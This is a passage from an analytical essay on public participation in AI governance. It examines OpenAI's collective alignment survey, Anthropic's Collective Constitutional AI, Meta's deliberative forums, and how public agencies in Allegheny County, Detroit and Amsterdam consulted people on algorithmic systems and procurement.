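OpenAI's main finding was that participants agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time, which the company took as a sign that the public largely supports the Spec. If this figure counts how often a participant and the ranker put two answers in the same order, a common way to compare rankings, then a random ranker would score 50%.

OpenAI had previously trained the ranker's underlying model on data about human preferences, and says this probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect preferences the model had already learned rather than the content of the Spec. OpenAI adds that a different model could have produced different rankings from the same text.

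An average also hides where people disagreed. Participants largely agreed on honesty, fairness and objectivity, where most people would be expected to want similar things. They disagreed mainly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. A company most needs some authority beyond its own opinion on these subjects, and OpenAI was also most cautious about doing what participants wanted on them.

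### What OpenAI adopted, refused and deferred

OpenAI separated proposals to clarify what the Spec already intended from proposals to change its principles. It said in advance that proposals affecting higher-level rules were less likely to succeed. Public opinion therefore had the least influence on the highest-level rules, which neither users nor developers can override.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary on a software vendor's page, gives the wording of one adopted change. The Spec had allowed general persuasive political content unless it exploited the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. In the new version, this permission explicitly covers content for a broad or unspecified audience, regardless of the topic, politician or party. This modest change makes the rule easier to apply evenly but leaves the original principle in place.

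Many participants also favoured letting the model tailor political content to particular audiences, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI deferred until it had done more research and product work. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same account of all three outcomes and points out that the company kept final authority.

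OpenAI was probably right to refuse, because participants judged each answer on its own. Liking one well-targeted campaign message does not mean approving of millions of them. OpenAI makes this point about its own method and says participants also judged erotica without considering children's safety or emotional dependence. But if the survey could not show what people would think after weighing the consequences, it could not give OpenAI much authority on the hardest questions.

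Advisers and investors, rather than the surveyed public, influenced what happened to the erotica proposal. According to OwnYourAI, OpenAI already intended to permit such content, so the survey supported an existing plan. Altman announced an "adult mode" for ChatGPT in October 2025. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that the company delayed it twice and then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. Advisers had warned about unhealthy emotional attachments, and some investors thought the profit would be too small to justify the damage to OpenAI's reputation. The company's age-estimation system also misclassified about one user in ten.

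These were good reasons to stop, and a well-informed public panel might have reached the same conclusion. But the survey's participants had no part in the decision, while investors could make their objections heard before it was final.

### What happened in later versions of the Spec

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list several improvements in the September 2025 version that were based on public input from the collective alignment process. The same entry lists changes to the sections on safety boundaries and truthfulness. The notes do not show which responses led to which sentences, so participants could not use them to find out what their own answers had changed.

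OpenAI's notes on the next three updates mention no public survey. The October 2025 update expanded the guidance on mental health and emotional reliance, the December update added principles for users under 18, and the August 2026 update clarified how models should relate to teenagers. The notes are short summaries and may leave out minor influences. Still, parents and teenagers might have useful opinions on questions such as whether a teenager's chatbot should behave like a friend.

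In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI presents public input as a continuing part of its method. The company says that many changes since the first version of the Model Spec came from public feedback, which it collects through forms, published criticism and deliberate efforts to gather democratic input. According to the document, anyone who works at OpenAI can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text. People outside the company can complain about a rule, but they have no vote on it and no right to a reply.

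In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model within what remains. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compares the old and new texts and finds the hierarchy of instructions fundamentally unchanged.

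OpenAI also cut back guidance that told the model to love humanity and be curious, and described this as retiring advice on style. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a style. This disagreement is about values, and would have suited a public consultation better than many questions about individual answers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI is asking the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck. The rules are already published, so the comments will matter only if OpenAI acts on them in the next version.

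### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, two years before OpenAI's survey, Anthropic tried a more open method. It worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops ways for the public to govern technology, to train a model on principles that members of the public had proposed. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI*.

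About 1,000 American adults took part through Polis, an online platform where people write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on those written by others. The organisers supplied the first few statements, and participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed statements that were hateful, irrelevant, repetitive or technically impossible to apply.

Polis sorts participants into groups that vote alike, and in this case it found two. The organisers favoured statements that both groups supported, using a score that multiplies the level of agreement in one group by the level in the other. For example, if 95% of the first group and 50% of the second agree with a statement, it scores 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475. A statement that 70% of each group supports scores 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 and ranks higher, even though slightly fewer people agree with it overall if the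 groups are the same size. This scoring makes it harder for one group to impose its preferences on the other.

Researchers then merged similar statements and rewrote them as training principles. For instance, a statement that the AI should be accessible to disabled people became an instruction to choose the response most accessible to them. Anthropic used these principles in its existing training method, constitutional AI. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) explains that in this method, a model judges its own output against a written constitution and rewrites it to comply. The model also compares pairs of answers by the same principles, and its choices provide the signal for further training.

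The team trained a second model on principles that Anthropic's staff wrote, and compared the two. The constitutions overlapped by roughly half. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and accessibility, and more often described good behaviour to encourage than bad behaviour to avoid. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people rated them similarly for helpfulness and harmlessness. On a test of social stereotypes, the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability and physical appearance. It was also more likely to reframe a contentious request positively, where the other model refused.

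This is good evidence that public principles can change a model's behaviour without making it less capable. Participants had more control than in OpenAI's survey because they could raise subjects the organisers had not thought of. Anthropic still chose the platform, the opening statements, the rules for removing statements and the final wording, and the experiment covered only how a chatbot should behave.

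Anthropic's experiment with public input had little influence on its products. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. Company staff wrote the much longer constitution published in January 2026, with comments from earlier Claude models and from outside experts in fields such as law, philosophy and psychology. Anthropic described no public vote on its contents. Experts may well have written a more coherent document than a thousand voters could, but Anthropic had shown that the public method worked and still chose a different one for its most important document.

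### Meta's community forums

In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum on generative AI with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants read briefing material, discussed it online in small groups and put questions to experts. They answered the same questionnaire before and after, so researchers could see how discussion had changed their opinions. Majorities in each country accepted that a chatbot could draw on a user's past conversations, as long as it told the user.

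In discussions like this, participants can hear about a risk before they give an opinion, which addresses one weakness of OpenAI's survey. But Meta sponsored the forum and chose the subject, and the results were only advisory. Participants' approval of chatbots that remember conversations also suited Meta, which personalises its services. The finding could still be right, but Meta's interest in it is a reason to prefer deliberation convened by an independent body.

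Meta has also collected opinions on a larger scale. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* describes the Meta Community Alignment Dataset, a multilingual set of preferences that developers can use to train models. Meta recruited 15,000 people in five countries for it through the polling firm YouGov. Data like this can make a model suit more people, but the participants are doing work much like that of the contractors whom AI companies have long paid to rate answers, and those contractors do not govern the model.

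### What a thousand people can tell a company

A random sample of 1,000 people gives a good picture of a whole population. Pollsters express the uncertainty as a margin of error:

margin ≈ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here n is the number of people who answer and p is the share who give a particular answer. The margin is widest when opinion splits evenly, at p = 0.5. With 1,000 respondents, the margin is then 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,000), or about 3 percentage points. If 50% give a particular answer, the true figure is very likely between 47% and 53%.

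The margin of error is much larger for small groups. A minority that forms 2% of the population will have about 20 members in the sample, which gives a margin of 1.96 × √(0.25 / 20), or about 22 points. If 12 of the 20 find a model's answer insulting, the true share could be under 40% or over 80%, so the survey cannot show whether most of the minority object. Reducing the margin for this group to 3 points would require about 1,000 of its members, and therefore a general sample of about 50,000.

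Outside the United States, OpenAI's samples were smaller than these figures suggest. A third of the participants were in the United States, leaving an average of about 37 in each of the other 18 countries. Even a random sample of 37 has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. The company also recruited only people who could read English, so a larger sample recruited the same way would still exclude everyone who couldn't.

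A company can address this by recruiting extra members of small groups, but someone must then decide which groups to recruit from before anyone knows who will object. OpenAI did not design its exercise to capture such objections, since it concentrated on preferences that participants shared.

### Why more participants would not be enough

A larger sample reduces random error, but the company still chooses the questions and the possible answers. Suppose a question offers four answers, and 60% of the public would prefer a fifth that the company didn't include. Neither a survey of 1,000 people nor one of ten million will record any votes for it. The larger survey may even be more misleading, because its result will look more authoritative.

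People who rank answers about an election cannot use their ranking to say that the company should delay the model, keep it out of schools or stop storing conversations. OpenAI's participants wrote their own criteria, which gave them some room to raise new points, but only about the answers in front of them.

Having more participants can even weaken their influence. OpenAI found that a researcher who read the responses interpreted some of them better than the automated method did, but that manual reading would not work well as the number of participants grew. With a million participants, an AI model would have to do most of the reading and drafting. OpenAI concedes that such a heavily automated process may not be legitimate enough, because people find the automated parts harder to interpret.

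*Participation versus Scale* (Young, Ehsan and colleagues, 2024) describes three conflicts between public participation and large-scale AI development. One is over where development happens. A company builds a model centrally and sells it everywhere, while participatory methods developed in particular places, where people could adapt a system to local needs. OpenAI's Spec, for instance, sets the same defaults for Kenya, Chile and the Netherlands.

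Companies and communities also disagree about who the public is. Companies tend to treat it as something they can calculate, such as a sample with the right proportions of each age and sex. Communities often define themselves by a shared problem. For example, claimants may see themselves as a group because the same software wrongly accused them of fraud, but recruiters' categories would not include that group.

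Companies and communities may also value input for different reasons. A company finds it useful if it improves the product or prevents a scandal, while participants may think they are entitled to a say even if the product gets no better. This difference matters when consultation costs more than it earns, because a company that values input only for its usefulness then has good reason to stop.

Young and colleagues do not think that scale makes participation impossible. They argue that participation needs its own investment, just as companies spent heavily on the infrastructure that let AI grow. This is persuasive for the first two conflicts, since money can pay for local panels and for organisations that represent people with a shared problem. It is less persuasive for the third, because more money would let a company hear more people but would not oblige it to act on what they said.

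### Why companies consult so little

For *Going Public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners and experts about public participation in commercial AI labs. Most saw it as a way to make AI benefit society, which suggests that a lack of good intentions is not the main obstacle. They said that participation was expensive, and that individual enthusiasts tended to run it separately, so teams seldom learned from one another. Some worried about exploiting participants, who might give their time and share painful experiences for little in return.

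Companies also had no incentive to be open about what they had done, because publishing a consultation invites questions about the advice they ignored. They could avoid those questions by never consulting. It is also difficult to decide whom to invite to a consultation on a general-purpose model when nobody knows how customers will use it. Groves and colleagues concluded that participation in the labs was piecemeal, gave participants no power over decisions and had little lasting effect.

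Twelve interviews cannot show how common these problems are, and the research came before most of the exercises described above. OpenAI and Anthropic have since been more open than its findings would suggest, publishing their methods and some of their failures. Its conclusion about power still holds, because none of the later exercises obliged a company to do anything.

### The charge of participation-washing

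In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2022), Sloane, Moss and colleagues warn of participation-washing and of projects that extract knowledge or labour from communities without giving them power. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) makes a similar criticism of recent efforts to collect more diverse preferences, arguing that people provide input but have no power over the model's final configuration.

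OpenAI defends its public input projects as early experiments that improve defaults affecting everyone, and says that it publishes the data. Publishing the data deserves some credit. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), who work at OpenAI, released a dataset that pairs contested prompts with the criteria people used to judge the answers. Outsiders can use it to examine why a crowd preferred an answer as well as which one it chose. The researchers also used scores based on the criteria to find differences in behaviour between models in the GPT-5 family. A critic could in principle use the same data to show that a model's behaviour does not match what people asked for.

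OpenAI revised the Spec after its survey, so the charge is too strong if it means that participation changed nothing. OpenAI also published its reasons for the changes it refused, which a company interested only in appearances would be unlikely to do. In Arnstein's terms this is consultation, and OpenAI did not claim that participants had made the decisions. The charge is fairer when a company uses such an exercise as evidence that humanity is in control of AI. In its March 2026 account of the Spec, OpenAI says that it invests in collective alignment partly "to help keep humanity in control of how AI is used", but a survey cannot do that when the company designs it, interprets the results and may overrule them.

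OpenAI could give participants more power without letting survey results determine safety policy. It could let them choose some of the prompts, promise in advance to adopt any change that a set majority supports unless it publishes a reason for refusing, and ask them to approve the final wording. Only the promise would significantly limit the company's freedom, and the company could still refuse a dangerous proposal. OpenAI could have used one more questionnaire to ask the same thousand people whether the new wording matched what they meant.

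## How public agencies consult on AI and record the answers

Public agencies that consult people about AI usually have to show afterwards that they did. Officials count the meetings, list the organisations that attended and sort the comments by subject. Politicians and auditors then read these records instead of hearing from the people consulted. Pandey and Saxena (2026) argue in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* that this record-keeping helps explain why agencies so often consult people and then deploy a system largely unchanged.

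### The legibility trap

Pandey and Saxena call the problem the legibility trap. They take the idea of legibility from the political scientist James Scott, who argued that states simplify social life into standard forms so that officials can administer it. A welfare office, for example, might sort comments on new software under "privacy", "accuracy" and "ease of use". A claimant's complaint about a confusing letter would fit under "ease of use", but an objection to the office scoring people at all would fit under none of the headings, so the office would leave it out of the summary or record it as something milder, such as a concern about accuracy.

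In Pandey and Saxena's account, the trap arises when an agency can answer only for what it has recorded, chooses the headings for its records before it hears from anybody, and has no heading for the objections that would most limit its power. This can happen even when officials act in good faith throughout. Running the meeting better would not help, because the agency has already chosen the headings. Pandey and Saxena therefore doubt that the legal "teeth" proposed by Maas and Moreno Inglés would be enough. A law that requires consultation also requires proof of it, and officials would gather that proof in the same forms.

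Pandey and Saxena tested the idea on 22 documents, including contracts, evaluations, policies and reports of hearings, about three American cases. Eight concern a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, seven concern police face recognition in Detroit, and seven concern Oakland, where an ordinance requires public review before the city can buy surveillance technology. Both researchers coded the documents under five categories. They illustrate the categories with a sentence from Allegheny County's published answers to common questions, in which the county calls community engagement a priority and mentions six meetings held for the project.

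| Category | What the researchers looked for | What they found in the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Voice representation | Whether people are quoted, paraphrased, counted or missing | Only the county speaks |
| Input language | The words for what people contributed, from "feedback" to "refusal" | "Priority" and a number of meetings |
| Decision language | How the agency justifies its decision | Nothing here; elsewhere, accuracy |
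| Structural position | Where in the document people's views appear | A prominent place, but only for the process |
| Absence markers | What people said elsewhere that the document leaves out | Anything said at the meetings |

The coding depends on interpretation, so another reader could code the same sentence differently. The two researchers settled disagreements by discussion and did not publish how often they agreed. They chose the cases for their differences, so the study cannot show how common the trap is. The documents also record only what an agency wrote down, which may be much less than its officials heard and considered.

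### Who counted as the community in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016 to help decide which reports of possible child neglect to investigate. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) explains that the tool combines more than 100 facts about each child's case, from sources that include jail bookings and publicly funded mental health treatment. It produces a score from 1 to 20 based on the estimated risk that the child will enter foster care within two years. Staff see the highest score of any child in the report and make the final decision.

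Three of the county's six meetings were early sessions for "key external stakeholders" and funders. The other three were open meetings, and the county invited more than 30 groups to them, including the courts and a civil liberties organisation. The county says feedback influenced the project throughout, but gives no example in its answer on community involvement.

Pandey and Saxena conclude that "community" in Allegheny County meant service providers, advocates, foundations and a judge, while the families whose records the tool used appeared only as data. This is mostly fair but slightly too strong, because Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), an evaluation commissioned by the county, also lists "consumer groups" at the meetings, which may have included parents. According to the evaluation, people warned that the tool could worsen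 racial or socioeconomic disparities. Presenters answered that it should ideally leave less room for staff's own biases, and the county left race out of the score. Pandey and Saxena's summary of what the county documented mentions only data security and technical validation.

Evidence on the presenters' answer is mixed. A Stanford University evaluation found that racial disparities in case openings fell after the county introduced the tool. But Pandey and Saxena cite a separate analysis in which the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity in investigation rates between Black and white children, which staff reduced to 9% using their own judgement.

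Other details in the evaluation support Pandey and Saxena. The meetings mainly explained a tool the county had already decided to use, and one participant complained that the presentation had not changed in two years. After the launch, Hornby Zeller Associates interviewed a dozen people, half of them from the county's child-welfare office and none identified as a parent. A family court judge among them said she could not assess the algorithm but trusted the people who had presented it. Most of this is informing, the third rung of Arnstein's ladder.

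The county did consult families on a later project to offer support to parents. *Community Engagement* (2020), by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, reports that the department held feedback sessions with families who had used its prevention services, and that "All input was incorporated into the development process." That cannot be literally true if any participants disagreed with each other, and it does not show whether anyone opposed the project.

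### What the ethics review compared

Before the launch, the county asked two academics, Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, to review the ethics of the screening tool. The county called them independent, although Dare had co-written a 2012 report on the same approach with several of the tool's developers. In *Ethical Analysis*, Dare and Gambrill (2017) found the tool ethically appropriate, subject to their recommendations.

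In their review, Dare and Gambrill discussed consent, stigma and racial bias in the data, and warned the county not to use the tool as an excuse to cut staff. Pandey and Saxena go too far in saying that the review stayed entirely within a framework of predictive accuracy. But at nearly every point Dare and Gambrill compared the tool with the existing system, in which staff already made mistakes and could be biased. A more accurate tool will almost always look better in that comparison, and they found it "hard to conceive of an ethical argument against" using the most accurate one.

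Someone who objects to the premise would reject the comparison. The tool uses records of publicly funded treatment, so a poor mother's therapy can contribute to her family's score, while therapy that a richer mother pays for herself does not appear in those records. Better predictions do not settle whether the county should hold publicly funded treatment against anyone. Dare and Gambrill considered poverty as a possible explanation for racial disparities but did not ask whether using public services should count as a sign of risk.

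Allegheny County's Department of Human Services narrowed the review further in its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017). It accepted the advice on training and monitoring but decided that consent and privacy were not relevant concerns, since its staff could already see the data. Dare and Gambrill had asked for rules on using information about relatives only loosely connected to a report.

An ethics review can also cover whether targeting is proportionate and whether a system might gradually spread to new uses, known as function creep. *Ethical Report Concerning Predictive Modelling in the Allegheny Babies and Families Project* (Veale, 2019), a draft review of the county's later project, has a separate section on each.

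### Detroit's hearings on face recognition

In Detroit, opponents of face recognition spoke for themselves in public. The police had added it to Project Green Light, which links them to cameras at local businesses, under a 2017 contract that the city council had not approved. The council voted to extend the contract on 29 September 2020, after a long campaign against it. Tawana Petty, an organiser, told councillors that the city was using the technology against Black residents even though it was racially biased and predominantly white cities were banning it.

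Councillor James Tate explained his vote by saying that crime victims want "any and all tools" that might bring justice. Pandey and Saxena argue that this turned Petty's statement into one preference among several, which the council could then override. They borrow the philosopher Kelly Oliver's distinction between testimony, which an institution can file as somebody's opinion, and witnessing, which attests to a harm built into the system itself. They argue that Petty was witnessing and that the council had no way to receive it.

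If some residents dislike cameras and others want more, a councillor can reasonably side with the larger group. But majority support doesn't answer the objection that the software misidentifies Black people more often. To answer it, councillors would need to dispute the error rates or explain to the people affected why the benefits justify the errors, and Tate does neither in the quoted remarks.

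However, Pandey and Saxena's evidence for what happened at the hearing is a news report by the radio station WDET. A journalist picks a few quotations from a long meeting, so the report cannot show that councillors never discussed racial bias. Elected councillors are also supposed to weigh competing claims, and people can lose a vote after a fair hearing.

Petty described herself as "beyond exhausted" after years of organising. Pandey and Saxena treat this as evidence of a separate harm, in which people who speak repeatedly and get no real answer lose their capacity to act politically. The harm is plausible, but one campaigner's exhaustion is not enough to distinguish it from the ordinary strain of losing. The campaign did lead to a 2021 ordinance on police surveillance.

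### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam is a harder case for the theory, because a council that included welfare recipients formally asked the city to abandon an AI system, and the city kept a clear record of the request. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the case, drawing on a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

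The city began designing Smart Check in 2019. At the time, a caseworker read each welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted software to choose the cases instead, so it could investigate fewer people and find more real errors. It also wanted to avoid repeating the national childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud.

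The designers trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations to find which features of an application tended to go with errors. It used 15 of them, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because these can reveal ethnicity indirectly. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that largely adds up a separate contribution from each feature. Staff could therefore see how much an applicant's assets, for instance, had raised the score.

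In autumn 2021 city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, and two more meetings followed. The council objected to particular features, such as year of birth, and the designers removed age and reduced the number of features. But in March 2022 the council advised the city to stop the whole experiment. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so analysing everyone's personal data was disproportionate and infringed their fundamental rights.

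The city continued with the model and defined fairness as spreading wrongful investigations evenly, so that if the model wrongly flagged 10% of Dutch applicants, it should wrongly flag about 10% of everyone else. The first version failed this test in May 2022 because it was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

The team responded by reweighting the training data so that past applications with serious errors counted for less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and for more if the applicant had a Western one. This weakened the link the model had learned between errors and circumstances common among non-Western applicants. The team also tested its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do before introducing such a system.

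| Who or what selected the applications | Who was more likely to be wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals and women |
| First model, May 2022 | Non-Dutch nationals and men |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Dutch and non-Dutch nationals equally |
| Reweighted model, in the live pilot | Dutch nationals and women |

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighting could balance two large groups and still leave the model unfair to a smaller one, such as migrant women. He also thought it illegitimate to judge people's future behaviour from data about the past.

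### What the live pilot found

From April until the summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model while caseworkers assessed the same ones. In earlier internal tests, the model had been 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In the pilot, according to the Pulitzer Center article, it flagged more people than the caseworkers did and was no better at finding the applications that needed attention. The model was also biased again, this time against Dutch nationals and women. The journalists also found a bias against applicants with children, which the city had not tested for.

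The change likely occurred because the model was trained on data about people whom officials had already chosen to investigate, while the pilot covered ordinary applicants. A correction that balances the model for the first group may not work for the second.

*Slimme Check* (Goelzer, 2024), published on the city's research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The journalists' account is more persuasive on performance because they did their own analysis. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the city ran the journalists' tests on the real data and returned the combined results. The two accounts differ less on bias than they seem to, since the project's manager also said that the city could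 not definitely rule out discrimination.

### Who stopped Smart Check

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge of social affairs, announced in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. The Participation Council had asked for this 20 months earlier. Its advice had changed the model's features, but the council could not stop the project, and the city had gone on to test the system on real applicants.

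Groot Wassink based his decision on the pilot data, but staff drew a different conclusion from the same results and wanted about another 12 months to improve the model. Earlier that month, De Zwart had recommended that the city stop, arguing that the model risked automating unequal treatment and that nobody had shown it was necessary.

Elected councillors had little to do with starting the project and learned of the pilot only in March 2023. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, said the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote. The councillors had more influence at the end. Groot Wassink later told them that he would have struggled to defend a pilot that showed enormous bias, and that some parties would rightly have criticised him. After a technical briefing, the councillors endorsed the decision on 17 April 2024.

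According to Openresearch.amsterdam, citizen participation played a crucial role in development, and the councillors' concerns resembled the Participation Council's. But Groot Wassink stopped Smart Check because the city could not rule out discrimination, whereas the Participation Council thought that profiling applicants was disproportionate in any case. If the pilot had produced accurate and unbiased results, the city would probably have kept the system, even though the Participation Council's objection would have been just as strong.

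The project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Afterwards the city went back to relying on caseworkers, whom its own tests had found to be biased. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, said the council had always considered the existing system discriminatory too.

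### Did the agencies hear the objections and reject them?

Officials may have understood the objections and disagreed. Scott Hollander, who runs an organisation that represents children in Allegheny County's welfare system, told the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) that he had attended several of the meetings and thought people took the comments seriously. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services also published replies to Virginia Eubanks, who argued in a 2018 book that the tool profiled the poor. Those replies are not among Pandey and Saxena's 22 documents, so their claim that the objection about poverty never appears in the official record holds only for their sample. However, the county was replying to a well-known author after the tool had launched, and answering a parent before the launch would have been harder.

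Amsterdam argued in *Researchworthiness*, its entry for Smart Check in the national Algorithm Register, that the model was proportionate because it would lead to fewer unnecessary investigations. This was a substantive answer, but it compared the model with caseworkers, while the Participation Council compared it with not profiling people at all. Dare and Gambrill had made the same kind of comparison as the city in Allegheny. In both places, officials could defend the system sincerely and at length without addressing the objection to its premise.

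Smart Check is also evidence against part of the theory. The Participation Council's refusal was recorded in a formal letter, and the city's own research platform reports it plainly, so the problem was the council's lack of power, not how its refusal was recorded. A weaker version of the theory still holds, because the designers acted on the comments they could turn into changes to the model and set aside the demand to stop.

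Pandey and Saxena say they would be proved wrong by a single well-designed participatory process that held a deployed public AI system to account without any outside legal authority. Amsterdam's process does not qualify because it did not bind the city. But their theory is about how agencies record what people say, and an agency could record every objection perfectly and still overrule them all. The proposed test is therefore about participants' power rather than record-keeping.

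Agencies sometimes give up a system after criticism. *AFST Disparities*, a paper on the Allegheny tool, notes that Oregon stopped using a similar algorithm and California dropped its plans for one, in both cases at least partly because of concerns about racial equity. The officials may have listened well, or they may have listened because agencies already measure racial disparity.

Comparing what people said with what officials later wrote would provide better evidence. Lipton, in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, filed a public records request for the minutes of the county's community meetings, among other files, and the county released a large set of documents. If such minutes showed parents asking the county not to build the tool, while the later reports mentioned only data security, that would support the legibility trap. A decision paper from before the launch that stated the parents'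 objection fairly and answered it would support the rival explanation. If nobody at the meetings raised the objection, the more likely problem would be who was invited.

An experiment could go further by having some agencies add the question "Should we do this at all?" to their consultations and answer the responses in writing, while similar agencies kept their usual forms. If the trap is real, the first group should abandon or restrict more systems. If officials already hear these objections and reject them for good reasons, their records would improve but their decisions would stay much the same. Pandey and Saxena recommend that agencies publish demands not to deploy a system, and an honest agency would lose very little by doing so, whichever explanation is right.

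### Using AI to read agency records and comment on them

Agencies could also use AI to make their records easier for outsiders to understand. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, calls this quality "scrutability" and describes it as roughly the inverse of Scott's legibility, because it gives the public a clear view of the state rather than the reverse.

Caputo's main example is federal rulemaking in the United States, where agencies must publish most proposed rules, accept comments and respond to significant objections. One recent revision of the air quality standard for fine particles took three years, drew 700,000 comments and changed a single number. Few members of the public can follow such a process. Officials cannot give every comment proper attention, so they concentrate on those from well-resourced parties who might sue.

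Caputo proposes tools for three stages of public comment. First, a chatbot would explain the proposed rule in plain language, link to the underlying documents, and answer questions about a person's own situation. Second, a writing tool would help people draft their comments by asking how the rule affects them, what they dispute, what evidence they have and what they would prefer. Third, software would group the comments by the issue they raise, and the agency would answer each group. Form letters would show how widely people held a view but would not count as separate evidence.

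The second stage could easily reproduce the legibility trap. Caputo admits that structured comments might force people's concerns into pre-approved categories, and suggests that agencies keep accepting free text. But Caputo also wants the software to help people see when they have no "germane" objection, which requires someone to define what is germane. Software designed to collect comments on error rates might have labelled the objection to profiling from Amsterdam's Participation Council as off the subject. The third stage could have the opposite effect. If 5,000 people oppose a system outright, it is hard to leave them out of a summary, unless the software splits them up among narrower complaints.

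Agencies would control the chatbot, so they could use it to emphasise a proposal's benefits. Caputo would require them to present credible alternatives and the best arguments for each, have an independent body check samples of the chatbot's answers, and let affected parties sue over biased answers. Fake comments are another danger, because AI can easily imitate thousands of citizens. Identity checks would help but might deter people who have reason to fear the agency.

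Access would remain unequal, since a company can pay for better models and specialists who know how to use them. Caputo replies that such companies already dominate the process, so ordinary people may gain more from a free public tool. This is plausible when people want to understand a rule but less convincing when they want to influence one, because a company could use the same technology to produce far more evidence and legal argument than any group of citizens could answer.

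Finally, the supplier of these tools could gain power over the agencies that depend on them. That supplier might even be a company that the proposed rule would regulate. Caputo recommends that agencies sign contracts that let them audit the software and switch suppliers, employ staff who can evaluate the software, and use publicly built systems for the most important functions.

Caputo's proposals for public comment depend on a legal duty to invite comments and respond to them. That duty applies to federal rules, but Allegheny County and Detroit acquired their systems through contracts.

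## How governments buy AI, and laws that require approval first

Public agencies buy most of their AI systems from private companies, so a contract settles not only the price but also the data, definitions and thresholds, which somebody outside government has usually chosen before an official sees the product. An agency can refuse a system far more easily before buying it than after. Some American cities have therefore passed prior-approval laws, which forbid an agency to acquire or use a technology until an elected body has approved it in public.

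### How design choices pass to the supplier

Suppose a city wants software to decide which housing repairs its workers should do first. Purchasing rules differ between countries, but the process usually runs roughly like this.

| Step | What the city does | What the supplier may end up deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Officials describe a problem, such as a backlog of repairs | Little, unless a sales demonstration gave officials the idea |
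| Tender | Procurement staff publish requirements and invite bids | Anything the requirements leave open, such as what makes a repair urgent |
| Vendor claims | Staff compare the bids | Which tests to run and which results to report |
| Contract | Lawyers agree the price, data rights and confidentiality | What the city may inspect later, if it signs the supplier's standard terms |
| Set-up | Staff connect the software to city records | Default settings and thresholds |
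| Updates | The city receives new versions | When the model changes, and how |

The supplier often gains the most discretion from the tender. If the tender specifies only software that puts urgent repairs first, the supplier has to define urgency. It might train a model on past repairs, and if those were done faster for tenants who complained often, the model would learn to favour such tenants. The city would then be using a rule that none of its staff chose and perhaps none know about. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) cites Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger, who argue that AI bought in this way in effect makes policy. An update can change the policy again. The supplier might retrain the model so that broken heating outranks a leaking roof, and the city would hold no new tender because the contract already covers updates.

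### What vendors disclose

An agency could make some of these choices itself if it knew about them. In 2023 American state and local governments formed the GovAI Coalition, which wrote a standard form, the AI FactSheet, for agencies to have vendors fill in. Its 23 open-ended questions cover topics such as training data, performance and intended use. More than 300 public bodies now use it.

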